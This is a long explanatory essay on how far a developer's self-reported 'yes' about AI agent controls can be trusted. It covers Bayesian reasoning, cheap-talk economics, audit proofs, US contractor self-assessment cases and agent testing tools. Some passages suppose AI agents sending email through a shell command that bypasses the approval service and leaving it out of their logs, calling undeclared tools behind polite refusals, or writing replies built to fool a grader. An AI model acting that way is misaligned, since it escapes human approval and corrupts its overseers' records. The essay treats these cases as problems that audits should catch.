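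Mixing up "unknown" and "not applicable" can change the overall result. When OCIL combines several answers that must all be satisfactory, three passes and one "unknown" give "unknown", but three passes and one "not applicable" give "pass". A developer who doesn't know whether anyone has tested the shut-off procedure could therefore turn an "unknown" result into a "pass" by choosing "not applicable", perhaps by mistake.

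"Not applicable" is often an attestation too, so it needs a reason that someone can check. OpenSSF restricts the answer for some of its criteria. For example, a project can answer "not applicable" to the question about crediting people who report vulnerabilities only if it resolved no vulnerabilities in the past 12 months. For the document agent, a scanner could reject "not applicable" for check 7 if it found an email tool in the configuration.

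Tools also have to handle the value consistently after it is recorded, however they score it. OSSASAI's sample report gives a score of 73.7 for 14 passes among 19 controls. The 19 include one control marked "not applicable", and leaving it out would have given 77.8.

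## What does a developer's "yes" prove?

On 4 May 2026, R. Patel, the office manager in the example, answered yes when the audit tool asked whether staff had approved every email that the document agent sent outside the firm in April. If the tool keeps a reliable record, her answer establishes that a named person made a specific claim on a known date. It also establishes that she knew the firm was supposed to have this control, because the question described it. If a client discovers in June that an April email was sent without approval, the client can show Patel her answer and ask what happened.

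*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI companies that describe how they use their own models. Disclosure builds trust partly because it creates a record that outsiders can use to assess later claims and practices. Patel's firm has now answered the question, so it can no longer change its story without anyone noticing.

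But a claim can be false even if we can hold someone to it. Patel's yes doesn't even prove that she read the approval log, because the entry listing that as her basis is also just her statement.

### Four ways a yes can be false

Patel could be mistaken even if she read the log carefully. Suppose the log shows an approval for all 183 emails, but the agent sent one more through a shell command that bypassed the approval service.

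The answer could be **out of date**. If a release on 20 May starts sending some emails without approval, her yes correctly describes the agent in April but not in July.

She could have **read the question differently**, for example by counting emails to a sister company as internal.

Finally, she could be **lying**. She might remember that the summary went out without approval one Friday when the approvers were all away, but say yes because a client is waiting for the report.

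Only the liar is dishonest, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the others. Clearer wording would stop Patel from misreading the question but not from lying. A legal penalty might deter a lie, but it has little effect on someone who sincerely believes the answer. A respondent can also fall between lying and being mistaken, by suspecting that the log has gaps and deciding not to look. This seems likely to be more common than lying, since it takes less nerve.

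A customer who sees only the word "yes" can't tell these cases apart. They all weaken the answer as evidence in the same way, because in each case a developer without a working control still says yes.

### How much a yes should change the odds

Bayes' rule describes how to update a probability after seeing evidence. Let $C$ mean that the control exists and works, and $\neg C$ that it doesn't. In its likelihood-ratio form, the rule for a yes is:

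$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{yes})}{P(\neg C \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid C)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \neg C)}$$

The left side is the odds that the control exists, given that the developer said "yes". The first fraction on the right is the odds before the answer. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely developers are to say "yes" when they have the control as when they lack it.

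Here is an example with invented numbers. Before asking, a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm has the control, so the odds are 1 to 1. Firms that have it say yes 98% of the time, and firms that lack it say yes 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, so a yes raises the odds to 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 1.4 / 2.4, or about 58%.

For a no, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.067, and the probability drops to about 6%.

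Counting firms gives the same result. If 100 of 200 firms have the control, 98 of them say yes, and so do 70 of the 100 firms without it. A customer who hears yes is therefore dealing with one of 168 firms, 98 of which have the control. Of the 32 firms that say no, two have it.

Now suppose that only 10% of the firms without the control say yes. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8, and a yes raises the probability that a firm has the control from 50% to 91%. Firms that have the control answer as before, so the whole difference comes from the firms that lack it. To judge how much a yes proves, a customer therefore needs to know how often firms without the control say yes, and that figure has to come from checks of real answers.

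The starting probability matters too:

| Probability before the answer | After "yes", if 70% without the control say yes | After "no" | After "yes", if 10% without the control say yes | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 2% | 71% | under 1% |
| 50% | 58% | 6% | 91% | 2% |
| 90% | 93% | 38% | 99% | 17% |

If firms said yes equally often with and without the control, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the answer would not change the probability that a firm has the control. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral, and calls a signal good news if it becomes more likely as the true quality rises. A yes with a ratio of 1.4 is good news in this sense, but it is weak evidence that the firm has the control.

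### Why "no" is usually more informative

In the first example, a yes raised the probability that the developer had the control by 8 points, and a no lowered it by 44. Developers usually gain from saying yes, so those who lack the control are tempted to claim it, while those who have it rarely deny it. Most noes therefore come from developers who lack the control.

A common answer must also shift the probability less than a rare one. Before the customer asks, the chance of hearing yes is 84% and the chance of hearing no is 16%. The probabilities after each answer, weighted by those chances, must average to the original 50%, so a yes can't raise the probability very far.

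A no can be weaker evidence than a yes when firms often fail to recognise controls they have. For example, the developer may not know that the IT team holds back every external email until someone approves it. Suppose 40% of firms with the control say no, and only 10% of firms without it say yes. If the initial probability that a firm has the control is 50%, a yes raises it to 86%, while a no lowers it only to 31%.

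Developers can also have a reason to answer no. If the form requires three supporting documents after every yes, a busy developer may say no to avoid the work. And if a question is about a weakness, such as "Does the agent ever send emails without approval?", no makes the developer look better. An answer is usually more informative when it is against the developer's interest, as a yes would be here.

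Even an accurate "no" can mislead when the question is whether every email was approved. A careful firm that finds one unapproved email among 183 has to answer "no", while a firm that never looked may answer "yes". The first firm did miss an approval, but it may still have the better control.

### When talk is cheap

The 70% in the example was invented, but economists have studied what determines how often people make false claims. They call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. A tick on a questionnaire fits that definition quite well.

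*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than a receiver. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in.

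To see why, suppose the firm knows what share of the agent's emails the approvers read. The customer considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely and wants to give the control a rating equal to the true share. The firm wants a rating 10 points above the true share. Each side considers a rating above the one it wants as bad as a rating the same distance below.

If the customer believed exact figures, a firm at 60% would claim 70%. The customer would then subtract 10 points, so the firm would add 10 more, and the figures would become meaningless.

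The words "poor" and "good" can still carry information, however. Say that firms below some share $t$ say "poor" and firms above it say "good". The average firm that says "poor" is at $t/2$, and the average firm that says "good" is at $(t+100)/2$, so the customer gives those two ratings. A firm exactly at $t$ must be indifferent between them, which means that the rating it wants, $t+10$, lies halfway between:

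$$t + 10 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{t + 100}{2}\right), \quad \text{so } t = 30$$

The customer rates a firm that says "poor" at 15 and one that says "good" at 65. A firm at 20% wants a rating of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie and says "poor". But "good" covers everything from 30% to 100%, so a customer who hears it learns little. Three different words could carry information if the firm wanted only 5 extra points, but no words could if it wanted 25 or more.

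Crawford and Sobel prove more generally, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most detailed equilibrium available. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that interval equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, if the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk does no better than meaningless babbling. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two assumptions that economists sometimes make: that talk generally leads to efficient results, and that it is never credible.

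A developer who wants the best possible grade regardless of the truth is close to the babbling extreme, saying yes whether or not the control exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Most developers probably have mixed motives. Patel's firm wants the client's business, but it also wants to learn of any gap in its approvals before the gap exposes the client's documents to a stranger. The same person might therefore answer a private self-assessment more candidly than a form that a customer will read.

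### When silence is telling

The economics changes if the receiver can verify what the sender claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows how many. The seller can stay silent or be vague, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the claim.

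If the seller says, "There are at least six apples in the box," a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Likewise, a buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box, since even a seller with three apples would have gained by saying so. Buyers therefore assume the box holds the fewest apples the seller's statement allows, so the seller does best by revealing the exact number.

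Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misreport it. The buyer treats anything missing with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Suppose a firm leaves the question about April's approvals blank. If the tool checked every yes against a reliable approval log, firms with good approvals would be happy to answer and firms without them would be afraid to, so a blank would suggest that the firm lacked good approvals.

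If nobody checks the answers, a firm without approvals can just say yes instead of leaving the question blank. A blank may then come from someone who was busy or too honest to guess, and could even be a better sign than a careless yes. In Grossman's model, buyers assume that a seller who won't guarantee a checkable claim is lying, and treat the claim as though the seller had said nothing.

A claim must also be precise enough to verify. Grossman mentions a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A patient can't easily check this because "best" has no clear meaning. A developer's claim that "we have strong human oversight" is also hard to check, because "strong" has no clear meaning either.

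Even when claims are verifiable, a developer may have an innocent reason for staying silent. The apple seller knows the number of apples and can disclose it without harm, but Patel might not know about every email, and the firm might have to hand over a log full of clients' names. Charnock and colleagues point out that details about safeguards can also reveal a company's methods to competitors or help attackers get around the safeguards. They suggest giving sensitive details to trusted third parties and publishing only a summary. A firm that could do this has less excuse for staying silent.

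Milgrom notes that his result requires the buyer to notice when the salesman withholds something, which in effect means verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a variation where the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A firm that writes its own description of its safeguards has the same freedom to choose. A fixed list of questions removes much of that freedom, because omissions show up as blanks.

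When a buyer can't verify quality but can observe a failure, Grossman's answer is a warranty. A car buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but will notice if it breaks down, and a seller who refuses to offer full cover gives the buyer reason to suspect a bad car. Patel's firm can't easily prove that its approvers read each email, but it could promise to compensate the client if one reaches the wrong person. A yes backed by that promise could cost the firm money, though the promise is worth little if the client never finds out about the mistake.

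### Two worlds with the same records

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but an auditor may want a verdict that is guaranteed to be right. Zhao and colleagues prove that some sets of records can't provide one. Their proof depends on a model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
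- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder really gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule that reaches verdicts using only the records it reads is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The lemma is that if a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

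Because the records are the same in both worlds, the rule has to give the same verdict in both. The claim is true in only one of them, so "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one world.

The lemma applies to records in general, including Patel's answer. In the first world, the agent sent 183 emails in April, and staff approved them all. In the second, it also sent a 184th through the shell command, without approval, and left it out of its log. In both worlds, Patel reads the same approval log, talks to the same three approvers, who know nothing about the extra email, and honestly says yes. A rule that uses only her answer and the approval log therefore can't determine whether the claim is true. Her answer would be even less informative if she were willing to lie.

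This is consistent with the Bayesian calculation. The records can leave both possibilities open even when one is much more likely. A customer might reasonably think there is a 91% chance that the control exists, even though the auditor can't return a verdict of "supported".

An auditor with a suitable independent record can sometimes reach a verdict under this standard, because the model assumes away many of the worlds in which the evidence would be misleading. For example, it assumes that the gateway's records are accurate. The auditor must therefore trust whoever writes those records. If the gateway's administrator also works for the team under audit, the assumption may be false, in which case the proof provides no protection.

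### Why one exception is enough

Patel claims that staff approved every email. An auditor can disprove this by finding one email that nobody approved. Finding 182 approved emails doesn't prove it, because the 183rd could be unapproved, and so could an email that isn't on the list.

Zhao and colleagues prove the first half of this asymmetry for a policy that requires an approval for each action. Suppose the records show that the agent sent a particular email, and a complete approval log from an independent writer contains no approval that covers it. In their model, the agent must have sent the email, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party doesn't invent actions. The email also had no approval, because the complete log would contain it. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits these records, even if other records are missing.

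To support the claim, on the other hand, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, and Patel's yes can't provide that.

The assumption that firms omit actions but don't invent them is similar to the earlier reason for taking a "no" seriously, that people seldom make up facts that hurt them, and it has similar exceptions. For example, a test run could log emails that the agent never sent, and an auditor who trusted those entries could contradict a true claim.

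### Aren't most developers honest?

One can object that this is too suspicious, since many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it, and firms have reputations to protect. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. A firm that expects years of business from a client likewise has a strong reason not to risk it by giving a false answer on a form.

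This is a good reason to expect fewer lies, but a reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. Clients usually notice a faulty product, but they probably won't notice that their email went out unread unless it goes somewhere it shouldn't. Concern for reputation also does little to prevent honest errors. Patel may check more carefully because her name is on the answer, but she can't report an email that appears in none of the records she knows about.

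A high share of true answers also doesn't show that the questionnaire is useful. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 firms have the control, and the rates from the first example apply. Of the 900, 882 say yes, and so do 70 of the 100 without it. Almost 93% of the yeses are then true, but a customer who hadn't asked anyone would already have been right to expect the control in 90% of firms. The customer would still miss 70 of the 100 firms they most needed to find.

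Honesty makes a developer's yes strong evidence only if firms that lack the control commonly admit it. They may well do so in some settings, such as a long relationship in which the client often checks.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, addresses the same objection about model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. It accepts that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and disclose selectively, but argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card must also agree with the developer's usage policy and licence. It also recommends outside audits. For Patel's firm, the equivalent would be writing the approval promise into the client's contract. The firm would then have to think harder before saying yes, although the same mistaken belief could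 end up in both documents.

An unverified yes can still be useful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports an experiment with language models that audit code, using notes from software tools instead of developers' answers. The models already checked alarms against the code, but false assurances misled them. In an exploratory test, rewording each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised their accuracy from 0.64 to 0.82 when assurances were false, with no significant loss when the notes were true. Removing the assurances made the models miss more real flaws when the notes were true and relevant, reducing recall by 10 points. People who read audit reports may behave differently, but writing "to verify" next to Patel's answer takes little effort.

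## How accurate have self-reports been when someone checked?

To judge how far to trust Patel's yes, a customer needs to know how often firms say yes when they lack the control. Nobody seems to have published that number for AI agents. But the US government has collected security statements from its suppliers for years, and in some cases someone has checked them against an independent finding. Those cases concern ordinary networks and software, but the people answering were in much the same position as Patel.

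### What a check has to measure

Suppose an auditor investigates 100 randomly chosen yeses and finds that seven are false. That 7% is the share of yeses that are false, which can be very different from the share of firms without the control that say yes. The second figure is the one to use in Bayes' rule, so a low share of false yeses doesn't by itself show that the firms are honest.

The table applies the invented rates from the earlier example to 1,000 firms. Of the firms with the control, 98% say they have it, and so do 70% of the firms without it.

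| Firms that have the control | True yeses | False yeses | Share of yeses that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 196 | 560 | 74% |
| 500 | 490 | 350 | 42% |
| 900 | 882 | 70 | 7% |

Firms without the control are equally likely to claim it in every row, but the lower rows have fewer such firms. An auditor who checked only the "yes" answers in the last row would find few errors and might not learn that most firms without the control had claimed it. To find that out, the auditor would also have to count the firms that answered "no".

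The result also depends on how the auditor chooses which firms to check. Suppose 1,000 firms answer yes and 50 of those answers are false. Employees at ten of those 50 firms complain to the authorities, and so does one employee at a firm whose answer was true. Investigators check all 11 firms and find ten false answers, or 91%. They would also find 91% if 500 answers were false but the same 11 firms drew complaints. Enforcement cases can therefore show that a certain kind of false answer happens and how far from the truth it can be, but not how often it happens.

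Finally, a check has to be more accurate than the self-report it tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, report measurements by a company that repeatedly fetched public web pages and compared their hashes. Of 298 pages whose hash had changed, 294 were the same length as before, so comparing only lengths would have missed almost every change. If a firm admitted that its production files differed from the scanned ones, and a length comparison found no difference, the firm would probably be right.

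### Defence contractors' scores

US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements in a NIST standard, SP 800-171. Until late 2020, submitting an offer counted as attesting that the contractor would implement them. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), the contract rules did not provide for the government to verify implementation before it awarded a contract. A contractor could list unmet requirements in a plan of action, with no enforceable deadline, and handle the information in the meantime. Because the attestation was a promise about the future, a firm could make it sincerely while many requirements were still unmet.

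The Department's Inspector General then audited how contractors protected this information on their own networks and found that they had not consistently implemented the requirements. The audit was an independent check on many firms' promises, but this finding does not show how often the firms broke them.

The 2020 rule introduced a score, which is 110 for a contractor that has implemented all 110 requirements and falls with each one missing. Some requirements must be worth more than one point, because the lowest possible score is −203, which is 313 points below the maximum.

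The rule also has three levels of assessment. The contractor does the Basic assessment, while government staff do the Medium and High ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), every Basic score has a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated it.

When the government assesses a contractor that has already scored itself, it can compare two results for what should be the same system. Doing this for all such contractors would come close to showing how accurate self-reports are, but it would not describe the average contractor. The Department said it could not visit about 220,000 contractors every three years, which would take roughly 200 assessments a day, and that its own assessors were better suited to targeted assessments of a subset. The contractors it targets may be worse than the rest, or just more important.

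The Department planned to reach the others by requiring certificates from accredited outside assessors under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that the phase introducing outside assessments was due to start on 10 November 2026, but the Trump administration suspended it in July. For now, the programme requires only self-assessment.

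The same article describes a survey of 302 contractors that Merrill Research conducted for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. The share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

The survey included no independent check, so it compares one self-report with another and cannot show whether contractors are knowingly inflating their scores. Some may be, but the timing suggests a different explanation. Merrill asked its questions in May 2026, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November. A firm preparing for that visit would probably fix some controls and examine the rest more closely, which could raise its score and lower its confidence. If so, the less confident contractors of 2026 may have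 been more accurate than the confident ones of 2024.

The survey also found that only 1% of contractors considered themselves completely prepared for certification. This is consistent with the 65%, because a contractor can be confident both that its score is 51 and that 51 is too low.

Before 2025, the average score in this survey had never been positive. A negative average means that respondents had typically lost more than 110 of the 313 points, so many of them admitted to large gaps. This is some evidence that self-reporters don't always claim to have everything in place. But answering a survey is different from answering a customer, and the survey doesn't show whether contractors gave the government the same numbers.

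### MORSECORP's 104

MORSECORP, a contractor to the US Army and Air Force, submitted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSECORP had reported losing six of the 313 points, and the consultant found it had lost 252.

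A decline in the company's security during the 18 months between the two scores is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In the settlement, MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023, and that the lack of some controls could have led to significant exploitation of its network or theft of defence information.

It is harder to tell whether the 104 was a deliberate lie or a mistake. The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it was not complying. *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, adds that the company's own head of security had brought the original lawsuit, alleging that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply. But MORSECORP did not admit that anyone knew in January 2021 that the 104 was wrong.

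The score may have started as a careless mistake. The regulations require a contractor to base its self-assessment on a review of its system security plans, which describe each system and how it meets the requirements. MORSECORP admitted that it had no consolidated written plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it submitted the score. Whoever calculated the 104 had very new plans to work from at best. An audit tool that asked for the basis of the score might have exposed this without examining any computers.

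MORSECORP knew of the problem by July 2022, when a third party gave it a lower score, but it left the 104 in the government's system for another 11 months. The head of security sued in January 2023, the government served a subpoena in March, and the company updated its score in June. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), from another law firm, Crowell & Moring, calls this the first settlement of its kind to rest on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after receiving a lower one from a third party. A tool that records attestations should therefore void an answer when an outside assessor reaches a worse result, and should ask respondents directly whether that has happened.

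The public knows about MORSECORP because an employee with access to the facts sued. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the case as the ninth settlement under an initiative the Justice Department announced in 2021. Nine settlements could mean that few contractors give false answers or that few false answers are discovered.

### Does legal liability make answers more accurate?

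MORSECORP paid under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000, about 18% of the settlement.

There is a good argument that such a law makes self-reports more accurate. Employees can often find out that an answer was false, even though customers may never do so, and the Act pays employees to report it. A manager who knows this has a reason to check the answers before signing.

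The MORSECORP case gives limited support to that argument. The company risked liability both when it submitted 104 and when it ignored the consultant's −142, but that risk did not lead it to report an accurate score. It corrected the score only after investigators demanded information. This suggests that, at least for this company, the prospect of an investigation mattered more than the existence of the law.

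We can't tell from such cases how often liability deters false reports, because only the failures become public. If a contractor calculates a flattering score, thinks about the legal risk and submits a lower one, no lawsuit follows and nobody hears about it. To measure deterrence, someone would have to ask similar firms the same question with and without legal consequences, then check both sets of answers.

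The Defense Department's rules rated confidence in contractors' self-assessed scores as "Low," even though contractors could be sued over them. Even if the threat of a lawsuit deterred every lie, checking would still be needed to catch honest mistakes.

### The secure-software attestation form

The US government relied on software suppliers' own reports on a larger scale in September 2022, when the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following secure development practices based on NIST guidance. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) made the producer's own statement the minimum requirement. Agencies could also demand supporting records, or an outside assessment for critical products.

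In the statement, the producer gave its name, described the products covered, and attested that it followed the practices listed on a standard form. Young preferred statements about a whole company or product line, so that every agency could reuse them. But a single yes might then cover dozens of products built by different teams, and it could be true of most of them but false of the one an agency was buying.

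The policy was better at handling producers who answered no. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice had to identify it, document how it reduced the resulting risk, and draw up a plan. If the agency was satisfied, it could still use the software. This gave producers less reason to lie than if they lost the sale for any no answer. But Young also told agencies to keep these documents from being posted publicly, so an outsider could not count how often producers answered no.

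The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. That was about six months after the last original deadline for collecting the statements. The forms did not require producers to submit any evidence, according to Federal News Network's *Biden cyber EO seeks proof of security from software vendors*.

Days before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden tried to add checks to software producers' attestations through an executive order (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that some providers commit to secure practices yet leave well-known, exploitable flaws in their software, but he gave no figure for how many. He set out to change federal contracts so that producers would have to submit supporting records with each attestation. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would check that every form was complete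 and continuously validate a sample against the records. The government would then publish the results by producer and software version, and Biden encouraged officials to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

If this programme had run, it might have produced the best public evidence on the accuracy of security attestations, though with two weaknesses. CISA would have validated the attestations of producers that claimed to follow the practices, so its failure rate would have been the share of those claims that were false. That share can look low when most producers follow the practices anyway. The records would also have come from the producers, so one with good paperwork and poor practice might have passed.

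President Trump removed these additions by order in June 2025 but left agencies with the duty to collect attestations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The White House called the additions "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" in a fact sheet.

In January 2026, Vought (2026) rescinded the 2022 policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, ending the duty to collect as well. He repeated the phrase from the fact sheet and argued that the policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security, distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must now set their own policies according to risk. They may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require a list of a product's software components on request.

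Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his organisation had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Its main concern had been that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. Lipner valued the form because one attestation was valid for the entire government. If every agency now writes its own requirements, he expects suppliers to spend time on custom paperwork that they could have spent making software more secure.

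The dispute was mainly about cost and consistency, and neither side offered evidence on how many attestations were true. The withdrawal of the requirement is therefore not evidence that the attestations were inaccurate. Vought had reason to call the process unproven, but the administration he served had cancelled the programme that could have tested it. Lipner wrote that agencies could know the suppliers who attested were following good practices, but they could know this only if the suppliers told the truth.

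Lipner's point about burden suggests that such a form should ask suppliers to attach some records of their secure practices, because without that request it was easy for any supplier to tick yes. He says that a mature supplier will almost certainly produce these records in the normal course of its work. It would therefore find it easy to attach some of them, while a supplier that doesn't follow the practices would have to create or fake them.

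### What is known about AI agents

There is much less evidence about agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package (software meant to block unsafe behaviour) that shipped with a fault: most of its rules silently failed to load. They cite a 2026 preprint by Taiko Toeda, whose title calls the package a "retrieval-context governor", presumably a filter for the documents that a system fetches and gives to its model.

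If the document agent had used this package and the audit tool had asked whether the agent had guardrails, an honest developer would have said yes, and a scanner that looked for the package in the agent's files would have confirmed the answer. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, cryptographic proof that the right package was installed would not have caught the problem by itself either. They conclude that an auditor needs a record of the configuration in force at run time. The audit tool could check how many rules the running system has loaded, or send it a harmless test document that one of the rules should block.

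This case shows how a developer could be sincerely wrong about whether a safeguard is active, but not how common such mistakes are. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, but this is not a measured error rate. The calculation relies on their assumption that an internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6. A measured value for that probability would be close to what a customer wants, because it would describe how often people disclose bad news about their own organisation's system. Plausible changes to this input and one other move the 5.9% to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such results as expected detection rates for real systems.

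Some agent self-reports would be fairly easy to check. For example, a developer can mark a tool on an MCP server as read-only. A researcher could draw servers at random from a public directory, call each tool in a sandbox and record whether it changed any data. Of the tools that changed data, the share marked read-only would be the false-yes rate that Bayes' rule needs. The researcher would miss tools that change data only after unusual requests, or only on somebody else's machine, so the number of false labels found would be a minimum.

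Testing Patel's answer would take a different kind of study, because it concerns what her colleagues do when an approval request appears. Researchers would have to compare such answers with independent mail records, and they would need permission from firms, including some that suspect the results will embarrass them. If only confident firms volunteered, the study would probably make attestations look more accurate than they are.

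## What turns a statement into verified evidence?

Patel's "yes" becomes better evidence when a source that her firm does not control confirms it. This is called corroboration, and the effort it takes varies a lot. Obtaining a document may take one email, while obtaining hardware proof of what a server loaded may require the firm to move its system to different machines. More effort doesn't always help, because even the most demanding method may not show whether a person approved an email.

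### Documents and live queries

For check 10, whether someone has tested the shut-off procedure, the firm could send a report by the engineer who ran the test. It could also send the hosting company's record that the agent's server stopped at 14:03 on 12 May and restarted at 14:20. Only the record is corroboration, because the firm wrote the report itself. But the record doesn't show why the server stopped, and it could have crashed. If the report gives the same times, the two documents together make a fairly convincing case that the test took place.

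Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest in their audit protocol that a third party establish who controls an auditor by looking at contracts, payment records and conflict-of-interest declarations. A payment record is harder to fake than a memo because the bank and the other company have their own copies.

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest comparing the developer's list of an agent's accounts, tools and access rights with live systems. These include the identity provider (which manages accounts), the secret store (which holds passwords and keys) and the configuration of any gateway the agent's traffic passes through. For example, the identity provider might list two accounts that can send email for the document agent when the developer mentioned only one. This wouldn't prove that any email went out without approval, but the auditor would know to check the unmentioned account.

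A live query suits check 9 best. The tool asks the production server for the hash of the configuration it is using and compares it with the hash of the scanned files. A match is good evidence against an honest mistake, such as a setting that someone changed after release and forgot about. It is weaker evidence against deception, because a dishonest firm could program the server to return the expected hash. A match also covers only the moment of the query, so it can't show which configuration was running in April.

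### Testing how the agent behaves

An agent with the right configuration may still do the wrong thing, because the model decides what to do with it. A behavioural test sends the agent requests and observes what happens. Red Hat's AgentTrust, the tool that tests agents against their agent cards, works like this:

1. It reads the card and writes three kinds of request. For the weather agent, "What's the weather in Paris?" is in scope and a request to schedule a meeting is out of scope. A question about how much snow Boston got last winter is a near miss, because it concerns the weather but not current conditions.
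2. It sends each request to the agent as an ordinary user message.
3. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it stays within the card.
4. If the tester can see inside the agent, AgentTrust looks up which tools the agent called. The tools called for in-scope requests form a baseline, and a language model judges whether each of them fits a skill on the card.
5. AgentTrust lowers the rating if the tool calls reveal a violation.

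Suppose a reply gets a rating of 0.8 in step 3. If the tool calls show nothing wrong, the rating stays at 0.8. If the agent used its declared weather tool to answer a question about hiking trails, the rating halves to 0.4. If the agent used a tool that doesn't fit the card, both the rating and the agent's overall score drop to zero. The rating also drops to zero if the agent answers a weather question from the model's memory when it normally looks the weather up.

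Checking tool calls catches agents whose replies are misleading. In one of Red Hat's examples, the agent receives an out-of-scope request, calls an undeclared tool while working out its answer, and then refuses politely and correctly. A tester who read only the reply would have given the agent a high mark.

Red Hat acknowledges several weaknesses. AgentTrust tests one message at a time, so it would miss problems that appear only over a long conversation. The language model that rates the replies may share the agent's blind spots, and someone could design an agent to write replies that score well. The baseline is also harder to build for an agent with dozens of tools, since ordinary requests may never use some of them. Red Hat reports no error rates for the method, so it is hard to know how reliable a good score is.

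A tester could run a similar test on the document agent in a sandbox, asking it to send an urgent email while no approver is available and checking whether it waits or bypasses the approval step. If it sends the email without approval, the test has shown that the control can fail. Handling a hundred requests correctly would be encouraging, but the agent might still behave differently in the scheduled Friday job.

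For check 8, the tester could send a few emails by every known route and look for them in the log. A missing entry would disprove the developer's yes answer. Check 10 is the easiest to test, because an auditor can settle the question by watching someone run the shut-off procedure. Running it makes a yes answer true even if it was false before.

### One claim in five states of evidence

An auditor has to use records to answer questions about the past. Zhao and colleagues follow their firm's claim about its March emails through five states of evidence. They invented the records, so the case shows how to reason from evidence but not how often each situation occurs.

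An authorization server issues the permissions that policy P-7 requires, which Zhao and colleagues call grants. The mail gateway calculates its own hash of every attachment it delivers, so an auditor can compare that hash with the one in the grant.

| State | What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's tool list and approval settings | Nothing about the emails sent in March |
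| B | Three logs that agree about one email | That email followed the policy |
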